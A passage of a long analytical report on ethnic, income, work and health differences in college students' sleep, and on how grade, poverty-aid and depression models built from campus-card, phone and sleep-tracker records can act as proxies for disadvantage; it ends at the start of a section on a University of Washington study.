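*Ethnoracial sleep disparities among college students living in dormitories* (2020) used data from 2,119 dormitory residents across the United States who took part in the National Health Interview Survey, a government survey, between 2004 and 2017. After adjustment for age, sex and region, Black residents were more likely than white residents to report short sleep. With the full set of adjustments, they were 1.30 times as likely to report it, but the margin of error ran from 0.98 to 1.71, so the gap could be due to chance.

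Hispanic and Asian residents did not report short sleep more often than white residents, and insomnia symptoms did not differ between the groups. Asian residents were 1.40 times as likely as white residents to wake up unrefreshed, the only difference that stood out. The sample had only about 150 Hispanic and 130 Asian students, too few to detect a modest difference, so the lack of other differences is weak evidence of equality.

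A smaller study at the University of California, Los Angeles, did find such differences. Rocha, Smola and colleagues (2025), in *College students' socioeconomic background and sleep during the first year of college*, followed 216 first-year students, 97 per cent of whom lived in dormitories. Most kept sleep diaries for two weeks in the autumn and two in the spring. After adjustment for sex and first-generation status, Latino students slept about 30 minutes less a night than white students, and Asian students about 17 minutes less. The national survey asked people about their usual sleep, and their answers may be too imprecise to show a difference of 17 minutes.

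### Asking students and measuring them

Diaries still rely on what students remember. A wrist monitor records movement and counts long periods of stillness as sleep. *Racial Disparities in Sleep Among Diverse Young Adults During the First Semester* (Yip, Lorenzo and colleagues, 2025) measured the sleep of the same 635 first-year students at a private university in the north-eastern United States with a survey, a two-week diary and a wrist monitor. The table gives each group's average sleep. The survey row shows a score from 0 (less than five hours) to 3 (more than seven).

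| Instrument | Asian | Black | Latino | Multiracial | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey score | 1.73 | 1.42 | 1.65 | 1.72 | 2.00 |
| Diary | 7 h 1 min | 6 h 48 min | 7 h 9 min | 7 h 0 min | 7 h 14 min |
| Wrist monitor | 7 h 19 min | 7 h 1 min | 7 h 13 min | 7 h 24 min | 7 h 28 min |

White students slept longest and Black students least in the survey, the diaries and the monitor data. The gap was 26 minutes in the diaries and 27 on the monitor. In the survey, Asian, Latino and multiracial students seemed to sleep less than white students, but on the monitor the only clear gaps in sleep length were between Black students and everyone else.

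Whether women or men appear to sleep less depends on how sleep is measured. Women reported shorter sleep than men in the survey, but the monitor recorded 7 hours 39 minutes for women and 7 hours 14 minutes for men. *Sociodemographic differences in young adult actigraphic sleep among a diverse, national sample* (2025), which put monitors on 442 Americans aged about 22, not all of them students, also found that women slept longer. Women report more sleep problems in other surveys too. In *Social, health-related, and environmental factors influencing sleep problems*, a German study, 26 per cent of women aged 18 to 31 reported difficulty sleeping, against 13 per cent of men. A model that scored short sleep as a risk would therefore tend to mark down women if the university used a questionnaire and men if it used a tracker.

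The sleep gap between Black and white Americans is better supported. In the national sample of 22-year-olds, Black participants slept less, fell asleep later and kept less regular hours than white participants, even after adjustment for sex, education and employment. *Racial Differences in Sleep Outcomes in the First Two Years of College* (Yip, Lorenzo and colleagues, 2026) followed 451 students from the same university project over four semesters, monitoring their sleep for two weeks in each. In the first semester, Black students averaged 6.9 hours and white students 7.5, but their bedtimes did not differ. By the end of the second year, Black students were going to bed later than every other group. A model fitted to first-semester bedtimes could therefore pick up a racial difference in later data that was absent from its training data.

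The same paper reports that sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep, fell for every minority group but not significantly for white students. This result is less reliable because the manufacturer discontinued the monitor partway through the study, and the last cohort wore another brand in its second year. When the researchers compared the two devices, the readings correlated strongly for total sleep (0.95) but weakly for efficiency (0.21).

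Even with the most consistent gap, the groups overlap heavily. At Los Angeles, students' average sleep had a standard deviation of 44 minutes. If students in the north-eastern sample varied as much, a randomly chosen Black student would have a shorter average than a randomly chosen white student about 67 times in 100. Sleep length alone would therefore be a poor guide to a student's race, with an AUC of 0.67, about the same as late return had for income in the invented dormitory.

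### Money shows up in regularity more than in hours

Income is less consistently linked to hours of sleep. Rocha and colleagues compared students by first-generation status, by how often they worried about paying for college, and by where they placed their family on a ladder of social standing. None of the three predicted how long students slept. The researchers suggest that flexible timetables let students make up for a short night by sleeping in the next day.

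Financial stress was instead associated with irregular sleep. The researchers measured irregularity as the gap between each night's sleep and the student's own average. This gap was 67 minutes for a typical student. It was about 11 minutes larger for each extra point on a four-point scale of financial stress, or about 10 minutes after adjustment for sex and ethnicity. Students with more financial stress also slept worse and found it harder to get up.

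First-generation students' sleep was about 13 minutes more irregular than other students', but this difference was no longer significant after the same adjustment. The adjustment can't separate the causes well, because the sample had only 46 first-generation students and 87 per cent of them were Latino or Asian.

This matters for features such as the entropy of shower times, which Yao and colleagues use to infer a lack of conscientiousness from an irregular routine. At Los Angeles, irregular sleep was partly a sign of worry about fees. Rocha and colleagues did not measure conscientiousness, so both explanations may hold, but a model that scores regular habits favourably is likely to penalise some students for being short of money.

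Direct comparisons by income come mainly from self-reports. *Inequalities in emerging adult college students’ sleep quality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yazdani, Hoyt and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 707 students from 374 American colleges in late April 2020. It used the Pittsburgh Sleep Quality Index, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 21, where a score above 5 means poor sleep. Students from households earning less than $54,000 had 1.87 times the odds of poor sleep of those from households earning $100,000 or more, after adjustment for sex, sexual orientation and race. Since 78 per cent of the whole sample slept poorly, this means that roughly 83 per cent of the lower-income group did, against 72 per cent of the higher-income group. Gay, lesbian, bisexual and other non-heterosexual students had 2.30 times the odds of heterosexual students. Sexual orientation, unlike income, is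 a protected characteristic in Britain. Race made little difference, except that Asian students slept better than white students. Many colleges had closed their campuses by then and many students had moved back home, so the income gap may reflect crowded or noisy homes that students would have avoided by living in a dormitory.

Suarez-Gomez, Nwakeze and colleagues (2026) surveyed 710 minority students at two institutions in the Bronx, New York, for *Sleep duration and food insecurity among minority urban college students*. Just over half lacked reliable access to enough food, which is one sign of poverty. Students who slept the recommended seven to nine hours had 2.3 times the odds of secure access to food. Sleep was not linked to grades in this sample, so whether sleep records predict grades because they reflect poverty needs testing on each campus.

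*The Effects of Socioeconomic Status, High School Start Time, and Sleep Health*, a University of Alabama study of 607 first-semester students, found that sleep duration mediated the link between parental income and grade average. The students reported their parents' income and their own sleep, and the registrar supplied their grades. In a mediation analysis, one regression estimates how much sleep changes with income, and another estimates how much grades change with sleep among students with the same income. The product of the two estimates is the part of the income gap in grades attributed to sleep.

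That calculation assumes that sleep affects grades and that nothing else drives both. If students from poorer families work longer hours, and those hours reduce both sleep and study time, the analysis would show the same mediation even if extra sleep did not improve marks. Sleep data can carry information about parental income whether or not sleep affects grades.

Pell grants, the federal grants for students from low-income families, should be a more reliable measure of income than students' own reports. Yip and colleagues state in their 2025 paper that recipients slept worse than other students on all three instruments, but their table shows recipients sleeping 7 hours 36 minutes according to the monitor, five minutes more than the others. Recipients also make up 61 per cent of the sample in that paper but 34 per cent in the 2026 paper on the same project. These figures would be more consistent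 if someone had swapped the labels for recipients and non-recipients, and then the survey result would also reverse. The data therefore can't show whether poorer students at that university slept less.

The link between disadvantage and short sleep can reverse outside the United States. *Sociodemographic inequalities in sleep duration and quality* used a cohort born in the Brazilian city of Pelotas in 1993. Poorer participants and Black or Brown participants reported sleeping longer than others, most clearly at ages 18 and 22. In a population like this, an American vendor's model that treated short sleep as a sign of trouble would tend to flag better-off people.

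### Paid work

The bar worker's late nights come from her job, but the studies contain little information about jobs like hers. *Associations between low household income and first generation* (2023) found that low-income and first-generation students worked more paid hours and slept worse than the student body as a whole. The comparison does not show that the work causes the poor sleep, because it cannot rule out stress, noise or illness.

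At Baylor, having a part-time job was associated with long sleep but had no clear link with short sleep. The association with long sleep disappeared once the researchers removed implausible answers. Their analysis recorded only whether a student had a job, so it grouped bar workers with students who spend two afternoons a week at a library desk. It also covered only the first weeks of university, when many students may not yet have found work.

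A job can even make sleep more regular. Among the 22-year-old Americans with wrist monitors, people without a job slept later and less regularly than those who worked full time. *Factors Related to Oversleeping in Korean Young Adults*, based on a nationally representative sample, linked oversleeping to work status and household income. Rocha and colleagues, however, found that individual students slept more regularly in terms when their financial stress rose. They suggest that some students had lost shifts, which left them with more time for sleep but less money. If so, a feature that measures sleep regularity would improve as a student's finances got worse.

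Night work is the hardest to study because researchers often exclude people who do it. *Early morning university classes are associated with impaired sleep and academic performance* analysed 7,329 nights of wrist-monitor data from 181 undergraduates at the National University of Singapore. Students who did paid work between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. could not take part, which would have ruled out the bar worker. The exclusion made sense because the researchers wanted to isolate the effect of class times. But a university that builds a model from its own door log or Wi-Fi records will include its night workers, and a study like this doesn't show what their records look like.

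### Illness and disability

Of the features, long sleep has the clearest connection to illness. The Baylor researchers suspect that an underlying condition, such as sleep apnoea, narcolepsy or depression, explains long sleepers' lower grades, and they advise universities to send these students to a doctor. They cite research in which nearly 40 per cent of young adults with depression slept long hours. That figure does not fit easily with their own survey, in which only 1.7 per cent of students reported long sleep. If one student in ten were depressed and 40 per cent of those slept long, the share would be at least 4 per cent. Depressed students may have skipped the question, underestimated their sleep, or differed from the patients in the earlier research.

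The studies with monitors leave out many students with health problems. Yip and colleagues did not admit students with a diagnosed sleep disorder, asthma or a chronic condition that would interfere with sleep. The Singapore study of class times admitted only non-smokers in good general health. Such exclusions could remove a sizeable group, since Suarez-Gomez and colleagues cite a study in which 27 per cent of students were at risk of a sleep disorder such as insomnia or restless legs. Monitors also count stillness as sleep, so they may record an hour of sleep for a student with insomnia who lies quietly awake for that hour.

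None of these studies compares students who have ADHD, chronic pain or a registered disability with other students on sleep, attendance or time at home. The Baylor researchers list learning and physical disabilities among the topics that still need study. An auditor checking whether a sleep feature disadvantages disabled students therefore cannot look up the size of any gap in sleep, and would have to measure it among the university's own students.

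Ill students are hard to identify because many have no diagnosis on file. *Mental health among first-generation college students* (Lipson, Diaz and colleagues, 2023) used survey answers from 192,202 students at 277 American campuses. Symptoms were common among both first-generation and other students, but only 33 per cent of first-generation students with symptoms had received therapy in the past year, compared with 43 per cent of the others. If a university used counselling records to identify ill students, it would miss a larger share of those who were first-generation, and its audit would understate how often a model mistakes their illness for lack of effort.

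Smaller studies have found higher rates of depression among first-generation students. They include *Associations between low household income and first generation* and a 2022 study by the research group behind Dartmouth's *Study Tracks Shifts in Student Mental Health During College* (2024), which collected phone-sensor data from first-year students. The phone study had 180 students, 27 of them first-generation, according to *Transitioning to College*. A few severely depressed students could move the average of a group that small, so the far larger Healthy Minds survey that Lipson and colleagues used is a better guide to how common symptoms are.

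### Who lives on campus

A door log covers only residents, so even before anyone analyses the door swipes, it shows whether a student lives in a dormitory. How informative that is depends on how many students live off campus, which varies by university. At Baylor, which encourages first-year students to live on campus, only 226 of the 6,002 lived elsewhere. In the two-year study in the north-east, 31 per cent were commuters, but the researchers deliberately recruited commuters, so the university's own share may differ. Among 638 first-year volunteers at the National University of Singapore, 44 per cent lived off campus.

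None of these studies reports where students live by family income or first-generation status. The national survey of American dormitory residents gives a breakdown by race (71 per cent white, 16 per cent Black, 7 per cent Hispanic and 6 per cent Asian), but without the same breakdown for students who live elsewhere, this is not enough to tell which groups a door log would leave out. The Singapore sample suggests that coverage can be uneven. In that sample, 61 per cent of women lived on campus, compared with 51 per cent of men, and only 6 of the 19 Malay students did, compared with 55 per cent of Chinese students. Rocha and colleagues note that students may lose their right to university housing after the first year, so a log that covers almost everyone in one year may cover a selected group in the next.

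In *A longitudinal study of sleep in university freshmen*, Soon, Chua and colleagues (2025) gave the Singapore volunteers rings that track sleep and collected 64,642 nights of data over 20 weeks. The researchers expected students living on campus to sleep longer because they did not have to commute. On weekdays, these residents got up 16 minutes later than commuters but went to bed 37 minutes later, and so slept 19 minutes less. At weekends the two groups slept equally long, so it is unlikely that residents simply needed less sleep.

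Time-use diaries explained part of the difference. In the four hours before bed, residents spent 60 minutes on social activities and student societies, compared with 17 for commuters, and 52 minutes on screens for leisure, compared with 86. Residents' late nights were therefore often social, and a model trained on both groups might give residents a higher risk score for taking part in campus life. The study did not record income or paid work, so some of the late nights may have had other causes.

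Timetables also affect the records. The Singapore students slept past the start of an eight o'clock first class 43 per cent of the time before the mid-term break and 52 per cent of the time afterwards. With a ten o'clock start, more than 80 per cent were awake in time. Two equally diligent students could have quite different waking times because of the courses they had to take.

### Dormitory logs in China

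Most Chinese undergraduates live in university dormitories, so a door log there covers nearly the whole student body. This removes one way a log can reveal income. In a hypothetical university of 2,000 students, 600 come from low-income families. If 200 of the 600 live on campus, compared with 1,000 of the other 1,400, then 800 students have no door record and half of them are poor. A model could use the missing record as a sign of low income. If 95 per cent of each group lives on campus, only 100 students have no record, and 30 of them are poor. This is the same proportion as in the whole university, so a missing record would not help a model predict income.

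The remaining information is when and where students swipe. Late entries are no easier to interpret in China than elsewhere. If a university charges more for its better buildings, the door number alone could separate richer students from poorer ones, even when everyone lives on campus.

House rules also affect what entry times mean. Where a dormitory locks its doors at eleven, most students will be back before then, and a resident could hardly hold a job that ends at one in the morning. Students who need such work may have to rent a room elsewhere, which would put them among the few without an entry record. Any late entries would come from students who have special permission or a friend to let them in. A 1 a.m. cut-off, which might pick out bar workers on an American campus, would flag almost nobody in such a dormitory, and entries just before eleven would reflect the rule more than students'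 habits.

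## Prediction studies: grades, poverty and illness inferred from daily records

Chinese universities have supplied the largest datasets for predicting grades from daily life, because their campus-card records cover so much of a student's day. Researchers have used these records to rank students by how regularly they live and how much they seem to study. University aid offices have used similar records to find students who are short of money. If staff can identify poor students from canteen payments, a grade model fitted to campus-card records may also pick up poverty, even if nobody intends it to.

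### Orderliness from meal and shower times

*Orderness Predicts Academic Performance* used records of 18,960 students at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, in Chengdu, from the start of their first year to the end of their third. The researchers wanted a measure of self-discipline that did not depend on how much a student studied, so they used the times at which students showered in the dormitories and ate in the canteens. The records covered an average of about 180 showers and 1,060 meals per student.

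They divided the day into 48 half-hour slots and replaced each time with the number of its slot. They then computed the "actual entropy" of the sequence,

S = ln n / L,

where n is the number of events and L is an average length. For each event, the researchers find the shortest run of slots, starting at that event, that has not occurred earlier in the record. L is the average length of these runs. In a repetitive record a run has to be long before it becomes new, so L is large and S is small. A student's orderliness is simply −S.

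Their example has five showers, at 21:05, 21:33, 21:13, 21:48 and 21:40, which become slots 43, 44, 43, 44 and 44. The first two showers fall in new slots, so each run has length 1. The run from the third shower has length 3, because "43" and "43, 44" have occurred before but "43, 44, 44" has not. The researchers count the last two showers as zero, which makes L equal to 1 and S equal to ln 5, or 1.61. By their definition, though, the fourth shower seems to start a new run, "44, 44", and counting it would lower S to 1.15. Such end effects matter less in a record with hundreds of events.

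The entropy that Yao and colleagues use depends only on how often each hour occurs, whereas actual entropy (S) also depends on the order of events. Neither measures how late events happen, so a student who showers at two every morning scores as orderly as one who showers at nine every evening. A student who works the same five bar shifts every week has a lower S, because the pattern repeats, than a colleague whose manager changes the rota each week, even if both work the same number of late nights. Unpredictable work therefore lowers a student's orderliness score more than night work does.

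Orderliness was weakly correlated with grades, with a rank correlation of 0.178 for meals and 0.148 for showers. Of two students picked at random, the one with more regular mealtimes would have the better grades about 56 times in 100. The researchers also measured "diligence" by counting library entries and payments for drinking water in the teaching buildings, which had correlations with grades of 0.187 and 0.215 respectively. The researchers used water payments as a stand-in for time spent in class because the teaching buildings had no card readers at the door.

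The researchers then used students' behaviour in one semester to predict how their grades would rank in the next. Using orderliness alone, the model ranked 60 to 62 per cent of pairs of students correctly, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. It ranked 63 to 67 per cent correctly using diligence alone, and 67 to 69 per cent using both.

Orderliness and diligence were almost unrelated, and the researchers conclude that orderliness has its own effect on grades. The weak relationship makes it unlikely that regular students get better grades just because they study more. But paid work, money worries and illness can disrupt mealtimes and lower grades, and the study had no data on them. The researchers still suggest that administrators guide students to behave like excellent students, so that they may become excellent themselves. That advice would help only if irregular meals lower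 grades, and a student whose mealtimes depend on her work shifts could not easily follow it.

### Dormitory, library and internet records

In the later study by Yao and colleagues, breakfast was the feature most closely linked to grades. The number of canteen swipes each student made between six and nine in the morning had a correlation of 0.36 with grades, higher than library visits, borrowed books or water fetched in the teaching buildings. The researchers counted breakfasts instead of measuring how regular they were because breakfast times depend on when a student's first class starts. This dependence is a problem for the earlier study, whose researchers chose meals partly because they considered them less sensitive to timetables.

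Researchers at the University of Iowa (2019) used nearly half a million dining-hall swipes by about 4,000 students in one semester to compute a measure that correlates with staying enrolled and graduating. A student may skip the dining hall because she overslept, but she may also be saving money or eating at work.

Yao and colleagues' full model, which also drew on supermarket purchases, printing and guessed bedtimes, had a rank correlation with actual grades of 0.30 in the first semester and 0.51 in the fifth. At those correlations, it would rank about 60 and 68 per cent of pairs of students correctly. Yao and colleagues suspect that first-semester grades still depend mostly on what students learned at school.

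The sleep features, which the researchers took from the first and last swipes of the day, raised the correlation by only 0.002 to 0.004. A university could drop them with almost no loss of accuracy, and the model would no longer score the bar worker on her bedtime, though her missed breakfasts would still count against her.

Yao and colleagues treat people who often swipe their cards beside a student as her companions. The companions' average grade rank had a correlation of 0.43 with her own and was more informative about her grades than any of her own habits. Friends may study together, or students with similar grades may seek each other out. But if students from similar backgrounds tend to eat together, companions' grades also reflect background, and Yao and colleagues had no data to separate these explanations.

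Cui, Zong and colleagues (2021), in *Tri-Branch Convolutional Neural Networks for Top-k Focused Academic Performance Prediction*, predicted academic performance directly from swipe records, without designing features. They recorded whether each of 8,199 students at a Chinese public university had swiped at each of 12 kinds of place, including the dormitory, library, bathroom and hospital, in each hour from six in the morning to midnight on each day of a year. This gives 78,840 yes-or-no entries per student. A neural network, fitted to 70 per cent of the students and tested on others, put 82.8 per cent of pairs of students in the right order. On the same records, a model using orderliness, diligence and waking time put about 60 per cent in the right order.

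| Study | Students | Behaviour used | Grades predicted | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Orderness Predicts Academic Performance* | 18,960 | Meals, showers, library, water | Next semester | 67–69% |
| Yao and colleagues | 6,597 | The same, plus breakfast, shopping, books, printing, guessed sleep | Same semester | About 60–68% |
| Cui and colleagues, full year | 8,199 | Presence at 12 kinds of place, by hour | Same year | 82.8% |
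| Cui and colleagues, first 30 days | 8,199 | Presence at 12 kinds of place, by hour | Same year | 79.4% |

The 82.8 per cent figure overstates what a university could achieve in practice, because the model used behaviour from the whole year to "predict" that year's grades. A student who failed the January exams may have changed her habits afterwards. The 30-day result is only slightly worse and is more useful for early warning.

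Identifying the weakest students is harder than putting random pairs of students in the right order. The average subject had about 86 test students, so ten names picked at random would include about one of the bottom ten. The model's list of ten included nearly five of them with a full year of records and nearly four with 30 days. Because the list was the same size as the group it was meant to identify, each student wrongly flagged meant another was missed. Even the best of these models therefore missed about half of the bottom ten.

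The network gave the most weight to mornings from six to eight, the lunch hour, and evenings from seven to nine. Cui and colleagues explain that students behave alike during classes and differ in their spare time. At eight in the evening, the bar worker may well be at work. The data stop at midnight, so the model would never receive her dormitory swipe at half past one, but it would still have her evenings with no recorded activity. Removing late door entries from a model therefore does not remove the other traces of a night job.

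A model with so much detail may pick up circumstances as well as habits. A student retaking a failed course may be in a teaching building when her classmates aren't, and a student on sick leave disappears from the records for weeks. Cui and colleagues compared accuracy across subjects, but none of the three studies in the table compared it across students with different incomes or states of health. All three had access to canteen payments, so they could at least have compared errors between students who spent little and students who spent a lot.

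*Surf or sleep?* used card spending to explain bedtimes, not to audit a grade model. The researchers took each student's last use of the campus network at night as the bedtime and sorted 4,249 students into two groups, with bedtimes peaking at half past ten in one and midnight in the other. They also split students into halves by average daily spending on the card. Spending was linked to bedtime in only one of the three year groups. This is weak evidence about income because card payments leave out off-campus purchases, and the researchers had already dropped 951 of the original 5,200 students for incomplete data. The dropped students probably include those who live or eat off campus.

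*Surf or sleep?* casts doubt on gaming as the usual reason for late nights. Depending on the year group, 39 to 50 per cent of the students who preferred games stayed up late, compared with 63 to 75 per cent of those who preferred videos. Yao and colleagues suggested that addiction to online games might explain the poor grades of students who go to bed after one. *Orderness Predicts Academic Performance* calls internet addiction the main cause of failure at Chinese universities and proposes using card records to find addicts. A system that treated late nights as a sign of gaming would mostly be wrong about the reason.

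Returning late can also be a sign of hard work. *Physical Fitness with Regular Lifestyle Is Positively Related to Academic Performance*, a study of Chinese medical and dental students, found that medical students who left the dormitory early and came back late went to the library and canteen more often. Among dental students there was no such link, and women's departure and return times differed from men's. A late door swipe could therefore be associated with frequent library visits in one faculty and with a student's sex in another, so a model that gave it the same weight across the university would not suit either faculty.

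### Sleep trackers and earlier grades

A university that wants to predict second-year grades already has first-year grades, but none of the three card models used them. Yao and colleagues defend this by arguing that grades arrive only once a term, while behaviour changes daily. Grades do come too late for a warning in a student's first weeks, but without a comparison, the studies can't show whether three years of card swipes improve on predictions made from a transcript.

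David Creswell, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues tested whether sleep helps predict students' grades once their earlier grades are known. They combined five studies in which first-year students at three American universities wore sleep trackers for about a month early in the term. According to The Washington Post (2023), more than 600 students took part, and each hour of nightly sleep lost was associated with an end-of-term grade average 0.07 points lower. The association was stronger among students who slept less than six hours, and it remained after the researchers accounted for the previous term's grades.

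The effect is small. In the north-eastern sample described earlier, Black students slept 27 minutes less than white students, as measured by a wrist monitor. At 0.07 grade points per hour of sleep, that gap corresponds to a difference of 0.03 points. If a university flags everyone with a predicted average below 3.2, sleep length alone will rarely change who is flagged, except among students close to that cutoff.

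Creswell and colleagues also found that variation in a student's bedtime did not predict grades, whereas the card studies found that regular habits did. One possible reason is that mealtimes and showers measure something other than sleep. Another is that regularity reflects something lasting about a student, such as her temperament or her need to work. Last term's grades would then already reflect its effect, so regularity would add little to a model that included those grades. The card studies could have tested this by adding previous grades to their models.

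The link between sleep and grades also changes over a degree. *Functional data analysis of college students' sleep patterns* followed students for four years and found that first-year students with a grade average one point higher slept 54 minutes longer. The link weakened in the second and third years and recovered in the fourth. The 54 minutes describes how sleep varies with grades, whereas Creswell's much smaller effect of 0.07 points describes how grades vary with sleep. Both can be true because students with the same grades sleep very different lengths of time, so the first figure does not mean that 54 more minutes of sleep would raise a student's average by a point. A model fitted to first-year students would give sleep too much weight if a university used it on second-years.

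The direction of the link between sleep and academic performance may also vary by place, since the four-year study cites research from Saudi Arabia in which poor sleepers did better.

There is also evidence that sleep itself affects grades and does not merely stand in for disadvantage. *Evidence on Sleep and Academic Achievement in First-Year University Students*, a review of earlier research, concludes that short sleepers' lower grades seem to persist after researchers adjust for sex, race, first-generation status, high school record, diet, stress and anxiety. However, the adjustments it lists do not include family income or paid work, the most obvious reasons for a bar worker to be both tired and behind with her reading. Adjusting for first-generation status also cannot replace an audit, which would need separate error rates for each group.

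### Canteen spending as a measure of poverty

The University of Science and Technology of China, in Hefei, has used canteen records to identify poor students since 2004. According to China Plus' *'Invisible aid' targets poor Chinese university students* (2017), a student who eats more than 60 canteen meals in a month and spends less than 200 yuan (about $30) on them receives 160 yuan without applying. The dean of student affairs said this supports poor students "in a more dignified manner" because they don't have to plead poverty in front of others.

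The rule allows an average of about 3.3 yuan a meal. Zhu (2017) reports in *College pays millions in 'stealth subsidies' to poor students* that the university at first looked only at average monthly spending, but soon realised that this also picked out students who were dieting. Requiring 60 meals excludes people who rarely eat in the canteen, whatever the reason.

The requirement also excludes some poor students. If the bar worker sleeps through breakfast and eats supper at the bar five nights a week, she eats about 30 lunches and nine suppers in the canteen each month. She would get nothing, however little she spends. A student who skips meals to save money would also get nothing. The university's records on either student would look much like those of a richer classmate who prefers restaurants.

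By 2017 the scheme had paid 6 million yuan to more than 40,000 students, according to a commentary from the Chinese news site The Paper that the university, USTC, reprinted on its site. That is about 150 yuan per student, so either a typical recipient got a single monthly payment or the 40,000 counts payments rather than people. The commentary also warns that some students may avoid the canteens to get the money. The 60-meal minimum makes this harder, though a student could still buy the cheapest dishes and eat again elsewhere.

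*Big data helps university customize financial support to students* (Yang, 2016) reports that Nanjing University of Science and Technology analysed two months of meal-card records for all its undergraduates and flagged 314 who ate more than 60 meals a month for less than 420 yuan. Counsellors who knew the students' circumstances then settled the final list, and 301 students received money on their cards. If the counsellors were right, about 96 per cent of the flags were correct.

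The counsellors started from the list of 314 students, so this result doesn't show how many poor students the rule missed. *Poverty in China's Colleges and the Targeting of Financial Aid* used a 2010 national survey to estimate that 22 per cent of Chinese college students were poor, meaning that they could not afford the basic cost of living on their campus. At that rate, 301 recipients would be all the poor students at a university with about 1,400 undergraduates. The Nanjing university is many times larger, so its rule probably found the very poorest students and missed most of the other poor students.

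The same survey found that ordinary need-based aid, for which students submit documents about their families, had a targeting error of more than 50 per cent. Even a crude rule based on canteen records might improve on this, at least as a supplement. Sixth Tone's *Universities Monitor Eating Habits to Subsidize Poor Students* (2017) describes such monitoring as already common at Chinese universities.

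Researchers have tried to improve on fixed rules. Guan, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Discovery of College Students in Financial Hardship*, start from the observation that hardship damages students' grades, mental health and social lives. The effect on grades is one of the conditions for omitted-variable bias in a grade model without income data. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis and Identification of Students with Financial Difficulties*, propose five behavioural features from smart cards. Yin and Yin (2023), in *Algorithm for identifying college students with financial difficulties*, compare each student's daily canteen spending with the averages for all students and for those the university already counts as poor. If the university's list leaves out certain kinds of poor students, the second average will leave them out too.

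Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) built the most elaborate system, which serves more than 17,000 students at Xi'an Jiaotong University and is described in *Supporting poverty-stricken college students in smart campus*. They argue that canteen payments alone are misleading because students also spend money off campus. They therefore added records of entry to dormitories, libraries, gyms and teaching buildings, as well as the kinds of shops students use and the prices they prefer. They also used a questionnaire in which first-year students report their parents' jobs, education, income and debts.

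Fewer than a quarter of the students were poor, so a model that labelled nobody poor would be right more than three-quarters of the time. The researchers therefore judged their methods by the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the poor students and is usually right when it labels somebody poor. The best method was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, trained on data in which the researchers had evened out the numbers of poor and other students.

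The researchers discarded features unrelated to poverty and kept those describing campus activities as well as spending. Like spending, where students went on campus could therefore act as a partial proxy for poverty. How strong a proxy location was is less clear, because the model also used the family questionnaire, which asks about income directly.

Like Xi'an Jiaotong, the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China tracks what students spend on campus, according to Wu and colleagues. Staff telephone or meet students with unusual patterns, ask about their families and circumstances, and offer a second subsidy if they need one. The orderliness study used card records from the same university. If a student's canteen habits suddenly changed there, the aid office might ask whether her family had lost its income, while a model like the one in the study would lower her predicted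 grades because her habits were less orderly.

### Depression and other illness

The Xi'an system also tracks changes in poor students' behaviour and alerts counsellors to those who seem to be struggling psychologically. Wu and colleagues cite research in which poor students with weak grades were more likely to have psychological problems, and they fear that each problem worsens the other. The same card records can reflect poverty, illness or academic trouble, and counsellors cannot tell from a change in behaviour alone which of them caused it. A student who takes a night job in October, for example, may suddenly eat fewer breakfasts and visit the library less. If she is well, an alert is unnecessary, but it does little harm if the counsellor only asks how she is.

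Research on detecting depression relies mainly on phones and sleep trackers. Participants carry the devices for weeks and fill in a standard questionnaire on symptoms such as low mood and loss of interest. Researchers then fit a model that predicts the questionnaire result from measures such as hours of sleep, time at home, distance travelled and phone use at night. The method depends on depression changing people's behaviour in similar ways.

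An invented example shows how a depression detector can fail for students who work nights. Of 1,000 students, 100 work nights, and a fifth of each group is depressed. Among the 900 who do not work nights, 60 per cent of the depressed students and 20 per cent of the others use their phones after two in the morning. Among the night workers, 80 per cent do so whether or not they are depressed, because they have just got home. If a detector flags everyone who uses a phone that late, about 43 per cent of the students it flags in the first group are depressed, roughly twice the base rate. Among night workers the figure is 20 per cent, no better than picking students at random.

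The detector flags nearly all night workers, whether or not they are depressed. It therefore misses only 20 per cent of depressed night workers, compared with 40 per cent of depressed students in the larger group. The usual comparison of missed students would hide the over-flagging and make the detector seem to serve night workers better.

Daniel Adler and colleagues found this kind of inconsistency in real data in 2024. They were studying why tools that estimate depression risk from phone sensors had worked well in small groups of similar people but worse in large, varied groups. The behaviours that predicted depression differed between demographic and socioeconomic groups, so their model rated some groups with more depression as lower risk than healthier groups. A college that offered counselling to the students with the highest scores would pass over some of those who needed it most.

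Han Zhang of the University of Washington and colleagues examined depression models in the same year. They argued that sex and race are too coarse for such audits, because the meaning of a behavioural record depends on a person's circumstances. They found unequal errors between groups defined by these circumstances. An audit by race and sex alone could therefore miss a model's poor performance for night workers or students who live with their parents.

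Most of the accuracy figures for grades date from before 2022 and probably understate how much can be inferred from the records. Cui and colleagues' network ranked about 80 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with about 60 per cent using older features from the same data. Researchers have since begun to convert phone and tracker records into text and ask large language models to judge a person's mental health from them. A method that extracts more information about grades from the same swipes and sleep logs will probably also extract more about poverty and illness.

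## One study in detail: grades predicted from first-week phone and sleep data

The Chinese card studies covered thousands of students but did not compare the models' errors across income or health groups. Zhang and colleagues studied fewer than 200 students a year at the University of Washington in Seattle, but they had data on sleep and time spent in dormitories, and they audited their models for fairness. Their models use data collected by the end of the first week of the spring term to predict whether a student's grade average for that term will be above 3.2.

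### The students

All the 2018 participants were first-year students. According to the University of Washington's *Single discrimination events alter college students daily behavior* (2019), the team recruited 209 of them from across the campus, and 41 per cent of the 176 who completed the study were engineering students. In 2019 some of the 2018 participants returned and new first-years joined. After excluding people with missing data, Zhang and colleagues analysed 188 students from 2018 and 196 from 2019.

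The same project later released its data to other researchers. *GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team paid participants up to $245 a year, depending on how fully they took part, and deliberately recruited extra women and students from immigrant families. It warns that people with severe depression may stop answering surveys or charging their phones. A student with a night job may also struggle to complete two surveys a week, so the sample probably underrepresents some of the students whose outcomes would be hardest for a campus-wide system to predict.

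The participants' grades averaged 3.48 in 2018 and 3.32 in 2019, above the university average of 3.2 that the researchers used as the cut-off. In 2018, 43 students (23 per cent) were at or below the cut-off, and in 2019, 63 were (32 per cent). The paper gives 66 for 2019, but it also counts 133 students above the cut-off, which leaves 63. Below, "struggling" refers to students at or below the cut-off.

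### Sleep, dormitory time and survey answers

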